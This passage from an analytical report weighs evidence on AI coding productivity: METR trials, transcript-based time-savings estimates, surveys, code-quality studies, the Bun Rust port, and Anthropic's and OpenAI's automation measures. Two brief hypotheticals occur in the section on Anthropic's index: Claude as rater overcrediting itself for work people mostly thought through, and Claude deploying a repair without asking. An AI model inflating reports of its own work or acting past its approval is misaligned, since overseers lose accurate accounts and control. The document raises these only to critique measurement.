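This was partly because the AI wasn't reliable enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might give large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might do so even in this setting.

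The trial's models are now long out of date, but its line counts still matter for a figure like Anthropic's. Developers with AI added 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. If a task of a given size took 47% more lines and 19% more time, they added roughly 24% more lines per hour worked while completing about 16% fewer tasks per hour. Measured by code volume, they would have seemed more productive. Developers gave mixed accounts of whether AI led them to do more than the task required, so some of the extra lines may have been useful additions.

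### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February, separating the ten developers who had returned from the first trial from the 47 new ones:

| Developers | Period and tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
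|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025, newer tools including agents | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| 47 new ones | From August 2025, newer tools including agents | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

The last column converts time into speed. A developer who needs 18% less time works 1.22 times as fast. Both later intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with a slight slowdown, but for the returning developers they are also consistent with working 1.6 times as fast.

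METR called the result an unreliable signal, mainly because the developers and tasks that AI would help most stayed out of the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

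A single missing task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All nine would take 36 hours without AI and 16.4 with it, so the developer is 2.2 times as fast with AI. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured speed with AI is only 1.1 times the speed without it.

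The first trial already had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define. The participant found a slowdown plausible for the earlier tools but much harder to believe for the models that followed.

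Agents caused other difficulties. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long the task had taken.

METR concluded that AI probably sped these developers up by more than its estimates show, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis, tried to allow for the selection with assumptions that deliberately favoured high speedups, and estimated a speedup of 20%. This is a useful check, but the result depends on assumptions about the missing work, which nobody timed.

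### A trial with a model from the third quarter

Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training).

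People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This is the METR trial most relevant to the S-1, because Fable 5 was available during the third quarter. But it measures the speedup over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, for example, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as without AI.

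The task also suits agents unusually well, because an agent can run the script, see how many seconds it took, and try again without asking anyone whether the result is good. Improvements of this kind often come quickly at first and slowly later, so a modest difference between two finished scripts can correspond to hours of work. This may be why the gain on this task looks so large, even though developers who lost Fable 5 in June merged nearly as many pull requests without it.

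### Estimating savings from transcripts

Trials without AI are also becoming more expensive, because the work takes longer and people dislike it. In February 2026, METR's Amy Deng tested a cheaper method in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. Deng used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January, and calculated a "time savings factor" for each person:

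*time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI*

Deng estimated the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who typed to three agents in the same window was credited with ten minutes, not thirty. This only approximates working time, because a one-word reply counts as ten minutes and a full window of silent reading counts as nothing.

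Deng used OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense each transcript, then GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng told GPT-5 to count no time for failed requests, abandoned work or setting up agents.

Suppose someone types messages at 9:03, 9:07 and 9:24. They fall into two ten-minute windows, so the time with AI counts as 20 minutes. If GPT-5 estimates that the result would have taken two hours by hand, the factor is 6.

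The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for day-to-day variation. The table gives the central estimates. Its last column gives a rough calculation of how much work each person would do in an eight-hour day if everything outside Claude Code took as long as before.

| Staff member | Hours a day with Claude Code | Main agents at once | Time savings factor | Multiple for the whole day |
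|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 11.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| B | 4.1 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The whole-day multiple is much lower than the factor for most people because they spend most of the day on other things. The median multiple is 1.9, while the median factor is 3.9. Person A is the exception and has Claude Code in use for over 11 hours on a typical active day. A often keeps more than ten terminal windows open and writes detailed plans so that agents can work alone for one to three hours or more.

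People who ran more agents at once had higher factors, though this doesn't prove that the extra agents caused them. Person A ran about twice as many agents as person G but had a factor five and a half times as high, so the number of agents can't fully explain the difference.

#### Why the factors are probably too high

Deng treats the factor as a soft upper bound on how much more productive a person became. One reason is that GPT-5 tends to overestimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with human ones for 34 transcripts, and most of GPT-5's were longer, though typically within a factor of two or three. GPT-5 assessed each session separately, so it could miss that a second session was a retry of the first. Its estimates were also for a general software engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been quicker.

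Several developers estimated their own time savings over a few days, and every answer was below the central estimate from their transcripts.

The other main reason is that people use agents for work they would never have done by hand. The highest factor for any single session, 196, came from one in which Person A typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools for organising knowledge. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken about 13 hours without AI. Even if that is right, a person working by hand might well have tried only three of the tools and picked one.

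Work that would not have existed without AI can make up a large share of the total. Deng checked eight of one employee's pull requests and found that three and a half were of this kind. They accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If that extra work had no value, a time savings factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1. It presumably has some value, so the right factor is somewhere between the two.

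Deng also compared the transcripts with code volume. For one employee, lines committed per day explained about 46% of the variation in the estimated amount of work. So line counts give some information about how much people do, at least when the same person is using the same tools. It is less clear that this holds between 2024 and 2026, when both the people and the tools changed.

### What developers say they gain

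For a 2025 study of its own engineers, Anthropic surveyed 132 technical staff in August, when its best models belonged to the Claude 4 family. They reported a productivity gain of about 50% and said that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise.

At that time, the survey results roughly matched the company's counts of pull requests and lines, which had risen 50% to 90%. The later code figures differ much more from what people report.

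Anthropic published its next survey numbers in November 2025, in the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5. The LessWrong user wunan relayed a summary by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who noted that heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, and the sample had fewer than 20 people.

The best survey of this kind extends beyond Anthropic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about *speed* (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and *value* (how much more useful their work had become). The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

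In METR's example of how the two can differ, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. The other 36 hours of work plus the 120 hours the website would have taken come to 156 hours of work done in 40. That is a speed multiple of 3.9, but the researcher has gained only a small website.

The same survey asked people to estimate their value multiple for three dates. The median was 1.3 for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027 (as a forecast). If these estimates are even roughly right, respondents' gains grew much more slowly than Anthropic's code volume, which was already at 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter of 2026.

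#### How far to trust these answers

There is good evidence that people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but with it they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would eliminate the entire 50% gain reported in Anthropic's 2025 survey.

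That would be too harsh, because Anthropic's staff were answering a question about productivity, not about the time a fixed task took, and they had newer tools and more practice with them. But the comparison shows that a reported gain of 50% can establish little by itself.

METR's 2026 survey also shows signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more when asked about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because the earlier trial had taught them to be careful or had made them too cautious. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those with strong views on AI could easily be overrepresented.

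However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools, which suggests the tools have some value. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and the question was hypothetical. An employee may also give up pay to avoid tedious work, even if the employer gets nothing extra.

METR (2026) raised similar objections to another Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they have to judge whether AI spending is worthwhile. That could help, although managers at a company that sells coding agents have their own reasons to be optimistic.

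Surveys generally give larger gains than experiments, but the gap is hard to interpret because the surveys are mostly newer, and a 2026 survey covers different models from a 2024 experiment. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had measured both perceived and actual gains for the same people on the same tasks.

### How one engineer could produce all of these numbers

The highest result among the seven people in Deng's study is far below 45. The S-1 figure could still be right, because an engineer can save only a little time on each important task and yet produce vastly more code.

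A hypothetical engineer completed five tasks a week in 2024, each requiring eight hours and 100 lines of code. In 2026, with AI, the same five tasks take 6.5 hours and 180 lines each. The engineer spends the remaining 7.5 hours directing agents on 40 side jobs, such as extra tests, dashboards and translations of old code. Each side job takes about 11 minutes of the engineer's time and produces 540 lines. The week's total is now 22,500 lines, compared with 500 in 2024.

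| What someone measures | Further assumption | Multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---:|
| Speed on the five main tasks | None | 1.2 |
| Value of the week's work | Each side job is worth half an hour of the old work | 1.5 |
| Time savings factor | Each side job would take four hours by hand | 5 |
| Lines of code | None | 45 |

The numbers are invented and show only that all four results can describe the same week. The most important assumption is the value of the side jobs. The value of the week would also be five times as high if each side job were worth the full four hours it would take by hand, but the engineer would have gained nothing if the side jobs were worthless.

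METR's first two trials would mostly miss the side jobs because they timed individual tasks. Deng suggests that this may understate what AI can do for people who run several agents at once. An agent might take three hours on a job that would take a person two, and still save the person most of those two hours. But researchers who included parallel work in a trial would also have to judge how much the additional results were worth, which they couldn't measure by timing the work.

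A large study of developers outside Anthropic found a similar pattern with smaller numbers. *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, summarises the work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by as much as 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Releases on popular app stores also rose, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews. The researchers attribute these gaps to the steps that people still do after the code is written.

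Better models must explain some of the gap between the early trials and the S-1. Multiplying the returning developers' speed of 1.22 times by the 1.8-fold gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 gives a rough estimate of 2.2. This mixes very different tasks and ignores any improvement between the tools of late 2025 and Opus 4.6, so the real number could be much higher. But if engineers in the third quarter were 2.2 times as fast on their old tasks, longer code, parallel agents and jobs that nobody did in 2024 would still have to account for a factor of about 20 in the 45-fold rise in lines of code.

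## Review, defects and the lasting value of merged code

A count of merged code does not show whether the code works, whether colleagues can build on it, or how much trouble it causes later.

### Anthropic's account of its own code quality

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and add to it. On the second criterion, the company said in June 2026 that Claude's code had been somewhat worse than human-written code in late 2025 and was now roughly equal. It expected Claude's code to be better within the year. The evidence for this assessment is the opinion of its staff, who did not all agree.

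If the staff were right, quality per line improved while volume grew quickly. But even if quality per line stays the same, much more code means many more faults in total. If a group of engineers caused 10 incidents a quarter in 2024, they would cause 450 with 45 times as much code and the same number of faults per line.

Anthropic relies partly on its automated Claude reviewer to prevent this. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is an improvement. In the example, though, catching a third would still leave 300 incidents, and getting back to 10 would mean catching almost 98% of the bugs. The example is probably too pessimistic, because much of the new code may be for experiments and internal tools that can't bring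 down the website.

Anthropic describes the bugs in the test as its engineers' mistakes, and the reviewer may be better or worse at finding Claude's. The company also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug.

The June essay's best example of useful volume is a set of over 800 fixes that Claude made in April. They cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000 in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or nearly one fix per working day, which seems believable for someone tracking down faults in unfamiliar code.

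The value of the fixes depends on how common the errors were. Customers would have noticed the difference if the errors had affected one request in a thousand, but hardly anyone would have if they had affected one in a million. Anthropic doesn't give the starting error rate, and it can't be worked out from the number of fixes or lines of code.

### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In the same month, Anthropic had to explain why many users thought Claude Code had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes:

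| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | March 4 | April 7 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 | April 20 |

When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save money. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

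The bug, which affected users in March, got past several human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards, Anthropic ran its code reviewer on the faulty pull requests again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other relevant repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. So stronger models and more context can improve automated review.

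In the other two changes, the code worked as intended. Internal tests had suggested that less reasoning would make Claude slightly less capable but much faster, which seemed a good trade until users complained. The instruction to keep messages short passed weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. A reviewer looking for coding mistakes would have found none in either change.

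A contribution count would include the faulty changes and the changes that undid them. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote any of these changes, and the three incidents can't show whether faults had become more common relative to the amount of code released. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, cited a different bug, on the Claude website, to argue that the company puts speed ahead of quality. It also pointed out that Anthropic built its Cowork product in 10 days, while Microsoft needed two to three months to launch a response. The bug and the quick launch are single cases and don't establish a rate.

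### Public pull requests attributed to Claude

There is far more data on Claude's code outside Anthropic. Amplifying counted 10.6 million public GitHub pull requests that credited Claude in the eight weeks to October 25, 2026. People merged 91.4% of them, and only 3.7% of the merged ones had any GitHub review record, even from a bot. In a separate sample of 120 pull requests merged in the summer, the median time from opening to merging was 38 minutes.

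These counts depend on labels. Claude Code normally adds a note to its work crediting Claude, and researchers search for that note. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, also looked for code branches whose names begin with "claude/" and for accounts that belong to the agent. The counts can miss Claude's work if a team removes the credit or loses it when squashing several commits into one. They can overstate Claude's contribution if someone rewrites most of its draft but leaves the credit in place. They also exclude private repositories.

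Personal projects probably account for much of the high merge rate and the lack of reviews. In one of Amplifying's samples, 8,630 people had opened 12,599 pull requests, or about 1.5 each. Someone working alone on a hobby project has no one else to ask and can merge a pull request a few minutes after opening it, so the merge shows only that the owner wanted the change.

Review is more common in more established projects. Another person had reviewed 30.5% of the merged pull requests in repositories that a company owned or at least 10 people had starred (GitHub's form of bookmarking). The median unreviewed pull request took about 22 minutes to merge, compared with nearly 33 hours for the median one with a human review. Some of that difference is probably because people ask for reviews of larger and riskier changes.

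Amplifying's two review figures are hard to reconcile. In its detailed sample, humans had reviewed 20% of merged pull requests, but its broad count found reviews on only 3.7%, even though that count includes reviews by bots. Either the sample contains unusually careful projects or the broad count misses some reviews.

These figures are a poor guide to code review at Anthropic. The company uses an automated reviewer, so nearly all of its merged code would count as reviewed if bot reviews were included. The public data don't help estimate how much of that code a person reads carefully.

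### What happens to projects that adopt agents

Several academic studies avoid part of this problem by following the same projects before and after they adopt AI tools and comparing them with similar projects that don't. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did this for the code editor Cursor. Agarwal and colleagues used nearly the same method for 518 open-source projects that adopted coding agents. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, then divided those projects by whether their repositories contained written instructions for AI tools.

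The researchers measured quality with a program that inspects code without running it. The program flags suspicious passages and measures complexity (how hard the code is to follow) and duplication (the share of lines that repeat code elsewhere in the project). In the table, "n.s." marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity | Duplication |
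|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopted Cursor | +29% | +30% | +41% | n.s. |
| Adopted agents as their first AI tool | +77% | +18% | +35% | n.s. |
| Adopted agents after an AI editor | n.s. | n.s. | +43% | n.s. |
| Agents first, no saved instructions | +48% | +24% | +53% | +15% |
| Agents first, with saved instructions | +69% | +14% | +27% | +14% |

Code complexity rose in every group, including the one that did not write more code. The agent studies also control for project size, so growth alone shouldn't explain the increase. The extra complexity lasted longer than the extra speed. Cursor adopters added significantly more code only in the first two months. Projects that moved from an AI editor to agents were adding about 61% less code by the sixth month, but their code was still more complex.

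Unlike in these projects, code volume at Anthropic kept climbing. Anthropic's models have also improved a great deal since the agent studies' data ended in November 2025. The company probably resembles the projects with saved instructions, since its employees have written thousands of such instructions for their agents.

Those projects did better, but the instructions may not be the reason. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instructions had saved any before they adopted agents. Teams that write instructions may be more careful in general, or use better models. The 40 projects with instructions for coordinating several agents, which are perhaps closest to Anthropic's way of working, had no clear rise in complexity but 31% more duplication. Copying a 50-line function into three places adds 150 lines to a volume count, and a later bug fix has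 to be made in every copy.

The duplication results are the least reliable in the table. Duplication rose by 15% and 14% in the two groups divided by instructions, but the earlier analysis of almost the same projects found a rise of only 8%, which could be chance. The average of two groups should normally lie between them, so something else must differ between the analyses. None of the measures counts defects, and agents may write code that scores as complex because of its style but works well.

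#### How long the code lasts

Other researchers track what happens to the code itself, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that their results depend heavily on how they measure it. It reports an analysis by Popescu and colleagues of five coding agents, including Claude Code, in which human commits were slightly more likely than each agent's to keep all their added lines. The analysis used periods of three days, one week and three weeks, according to *Will It Survive?* (2026).

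That measure penalizes long commits. Suppose every line has a 1% chance of being changed within three weeks, whoever wrote it. A 50-line commit then has a 61% chance of keeping all its lines, but a 200-line commit has only a 13% chance. If agents write longer commits, their code will look less durable even if each line is just as good.

The results differ when individual lines or files are compared. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also describes research in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as people's but needed correction 1.49 times as often. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that colleagues deleted or reverted similar amounts of agents' and engineers' code within 90 days. A correction may change only a line or two, so many corrections can have little effect on the total amount deleted.

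Later changes can also be a good sign, since developers may be building on code they find useful. Sawada and colleagues found that developers changed AI-generated files mostly to extend features, and human-written files mostly to fix bugs. People did about 83% of this maintenance on the AI-generated files, so the code still created work for them after the merge.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

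It takes months to see how well code holds up, but asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept a change is quicker. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around this question, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented it in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading rules, spending over 40 hours on each task.

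The maintainers first list "blockers", which are faults that would stop them from merging a change. A change with any blocker scores zero, and the others earn points for qualities such as readability. In one check, the graders run the model's own tests on the original, broken code. The tests should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't tested the repair.

One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of a multi-line warning, and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will be saved. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, though the code would have passed an ordinary test of the program's output.

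Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the model should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark.

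Maintainers would accept at least 45.5% of its changes. The share could be higher because an acceptable change can still lose points for style. If acceptable changes scored 90% on average, for example, the share would be about 51%.

That is still far below the 91.4% of public pull requests that people merged. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately difficult, and the model has to get them right without a reviewer's comments. At Anthropic, an engineer or the automated reviewer can send a change back, so the score is a better guide to unreviewed drafts than to merged code. People's code doesn't always meet this standard either. Cognition often found overlooked cases in the solutions that projects had merged, and used a different reference solution in 80% of the tasks.

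### A million new lines for the same program

Even a large amount of excellent code can add no features. In May 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, which he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Claude Code is built on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun from 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The work took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

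The port was meant to do exactly what the old program did, so it counts as zero new features. It also counts as 1 pull request, 6,778 commits or 1,009,272 added lines. Sumner's output was about 92,000 lines a day. The 800 API fixes would total only 16,000 lines even at 20 lines each, yet they may have mattered more to customers than the port did.

Nothing published shows whether Anthropic's code count includes Bun, which has its own public repository. The port can't have raised the third-quarter figure directly, because Sumner merged it in the second quarter. It could have affected the eightfold figure, although the cap on very large changes would have removed most of its effect.

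One port of this size wouldn't explain much of the rise anyway. Suppose Anthropic had 2,000 engineers and the 2024 average was 50 lines per working day. Over a quarter of 65 working days, a multiple of 1 would equal 6.5 million lines. The Bun port would add less than 0.2 to the multiple, and it would take nearly 240 such ports to raise the multiple from 8 to 45. Translations could still account for part of the rise if many teams were doing them, as the study of Anthropic's employees suggests some were.

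#### What users gained from the port

Sumner's reason for the port was safety. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early, the program can crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such crashes.

The new version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test, Sumner had Bun build the same project 2,000 times. By the end, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The new version was also 2% to 5% faster on most of the tasks tested. Willison (2026), a software developer, checked an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside it, so the new code was in everyday use by July.

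The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Several came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one safety check also added a file to a list. Zig ran the check every time, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished program, so the program never added the file. The version that developers used for testing kept the check and worked normally.

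Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputes much of this. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so is hardly neutral, but some of the objections are good. If Bun's tests missed so many bugs in the Zig code, they can't guarantee that a million new lines that people mostly haven't read are correct. Zig already offered the optimisation that Sumner credits for the extra speed. And the team could have made some of the other improvements, such as a smaller program, without changing languages.

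The memory improvements are harder to dismiss. The team had tried to fix one of the leaks in Zig but had not merged the fix, partly because it was hard to be sure it was correct without Rust's automatic clean-up.

The port is probably worth much less than it would have cost to write by hand. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, with other work on Bun on hold. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that such rewrites often take twice as long as planned, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must match. But Sumner says the team would never have done the port if it had taken that much work, and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

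## Measures of the work AI completes or leads

A measure that counted jobs would count the Bun port once, however many lines of code it took. Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of roughly this kind in autumn 2026. Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, and OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish the research tasks people give them.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

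The R&D Automation Index is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. The other two cover how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power. According to the index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

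The unit in these measures is a task, such as fixing a data pipeline or analysing an experiment. Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, listed over sixty tasks at AI companies, in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how much it thought current AI automates each one.

Leading a task ranks high on a scale of how much work AI does, but below full automation. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, because someone who leads a research project normally also decides its purpose.

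In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. This seems to fit the definition of leading. If the engineer had found the fault and told Claude which lines to change, Claude would only have assisted. If Claude had noticed the fault unprompted and deployed the repair without asking, it would have gone beyond leading. The repair could be the same 30 lines in all three cases, so they can't be distinguished by counting code.

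Because the 26% counts only tasks above a threshold, it can change much faster than the amount of help people get. In an extreme case, Claude might have done 45% of every task in February and 55% of every task in August. The share of work it led would then have risen from 0% to 100%, though its contribution to each task had grown by less than a quarter. The real change was surely less uniform, but part of the rise could come from many tasks crossing the threshold at about the same time.

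#### Which human hours count

Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a task that takes people two days counts for more than one that takes ten minutes. This keeps large numbers of trivial tasks from dominating the index, but the result depends heavily on which hours are used in the weights.

The hypothetical engineer from the timed-trial comparison spends 32.5 hours a week on five main tasks and 7.5 hours directing agents on 40 side jobs. By hand, the main tasks would take 40 hours and the side jobs 160. If AI leads all the side jobs and none of the main tasks, its share of the week's work could be any of these:

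| Hours used as weights | Share led by AI |
|---|---:|
| Hours the work would take by hand | 80% |
| Hours the engineer spends now | 19% |
| Hours spent on each kind of task in 2024 | 0% |

The first method gives full credit for work nobody would have done without AI. The second gives no weight to a task once it takes people no time, so a fully automated task would drop out of the index. The third ignores new kinds of work. A reader of Redwood Research's blog raised a similar objection to any "fraction of work done by AIs", arguing that having AI changes what work a company does.

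#### Claude as the rater

The ratings also come partly from Claude, which may miss what happened outside the record of a task. For example, two researchers might spend an hour working out an approach that one of them then types as a short prompt. Claude could therefore credit itself with leading work that people had mostly thought through.

Rater errors could change the measured share substantially. If the rater identified every task Claude led but also wrongly counted a tenth of the others as Claude-led, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of about 18%.

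The February figure is some evidence against an error that large. If the rater had also wrongly counted a tenth of the other tasks in February, the index would have started at about 10%, not under 1%. However, the error rate could have risen since. Few tasks may have been close calls in February, whereas by August Claude was doing a large part of many tasks. A newer Claude model might also rate tasks more generously than an older one.

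As a direct check, the employees who did the work could rate a sample of the same tasks. They might misjudge how much AI helped them, but they would know about the conversation. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have, and let them monitor metrics like this one.

### OpenAI's rate of unaided success

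OpenAI starts from the tasks its researchers hand to agents and estimates how many the agents complete without human intervention. It published the latest rates on November 18 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Tasks handed to agents | March | October |
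|---|---:|---:|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

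Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of the coding tasks. That is too harsh, because some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. The phrase "core software engineering" in the headline is also too broad, because the tasks covered one specialised kind of code.

The 79% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often training runs go wrong. If nothing was wrong in 79 of 100 checks, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 79% of the time. OpenAI may require more than that for a success, but separate rates for problems caught and false alarms would be more informative.

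#### How OpenAI judges success and length

OpenAI described its approach in September in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent classified each task by whether the work had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases can make the reported completion rate too high or too low. Suppose agents clearly completed 46 tasks and clearly failed 54, and another 50 were uncertain. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 31% to 64%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research than in routine engineering, because it is easier to check whether a script runs than whether an experiment was worth doing.

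In the six months before the September report, the requirement that nobody intervene excluded over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, since a person had intervened in them at least once. A researcher who sends one correction during a six-hour job still saves most of a day, but the job doesn't count as unaided.

The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, not measurements. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) pointed out that a model estimated the lengths in an earlier OpenAI report on Codex users. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete, instead based its times on skilled people's attempts at its 170 tasks.

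Models tend to overestimate how long tasks take, as GPT-5 did in Deng's transcript study. If OpenAI's estimates were double the true times, the 46% would apply to tasks of one to two hours. That would make the agents less impressive, but the error wouldn't explain the rise since March unless it had changed.

#### The effect of choosing what to hand over

OpenAI's measure includes only tasks that someone chose to give an agent. A researcher who learns that agents are good at monitoring runs and bad at serving code will give them more monitoring tasks and fewer serving-code tasks. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks and serving code 80%, the two rates above give an overall success rate of 36%. If monitoring rises to 60% and serving code falls to 40%, the overall rate is 57%, even though the agents have not improved.

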